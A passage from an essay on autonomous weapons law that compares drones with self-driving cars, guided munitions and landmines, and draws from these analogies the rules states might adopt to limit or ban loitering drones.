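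Crootof concludes that states need new law because every available analogy misrepresents something important. But all analogies leave something out, and she accepts that the best one depends on the question. For example, a self-driving truck is a vehicle for deciding whether speed limits apply to it, but more like a driver for deciding who pays after a crash.

The comparison with cars can test whether someone is consistent, as Dombrovszki uses it, but it can mislead when used as evidence about weapons. Even a perfect crash record for Waymo wouldn't show how often a drone mistakes a farmer for a fighter.

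### Guided bombs and landmines as alternatives

Precision-guided munitions are closer to autonomous weapons than cars are, because armies use them against enemies who try to avoid being hit. Crootof writes that as weapons became more accurate, people became less willing to accept civilian deaths as proportionate. She quotes another scholar who holds that many bombs dropped from high altitude in the Second World War would count as indiscriminate today.

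Better technology can therefore raise the standard for everyone while a person still chooses the target. The law of war already requires commanders to take feasible precautions when they choose a weapon, so an army that has accurate bombs may have to use them instead of less accurate ones when it attacks near civilians. This reasoning resembles Sparrow and Howard's argument for safer cars, but it implies a duty to use better guidance, not to remove the person. The person who chooses the target doesn't have to see it. Pilots use radar to launch the American AMRAAM missile at aircraft too far away to see, and Horowitz says people don't regard the missile as inherently unethical.

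A landmine is a better comparison for a weapon that waits for a target. The soldier who lays it doesn't know who will set it off or when, and the fighting may have moved elsewhere by then. Most recorded mine victims are civilians. Crootof doesn't consider an ordinary mine autonomous, because it only responds to a fixed trigger. A mine also stays where it was laid, while a drone can make mistakes across a whole city.

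States have dealt with mines mainly by banning or limiting them, not by asking whether mines make fewer mistakes than soldiers. A 1997 treaty bans anti-personnel mines but allows anti-vehicle mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and five countries that border Russia have left it since 2025.

Whether a drone is more like a guided bomb or a mine depends on how much its user knows about the target. If a pilot marks a tank and the drone steers itself through jamming, it is like a guided bomb, because a person has already made the most important choice. If a commander sends a drone to circle a town for six hours and attack any armed man it finds, she knows little more about its victims than a soldier who lays a mine. Rules like those for vehicle mines would limit where and how long that drone can search and require that she can switch it off, while rules like those for anti-personnel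 mines would ban it, even if it made fewer mistakes than a soldier.
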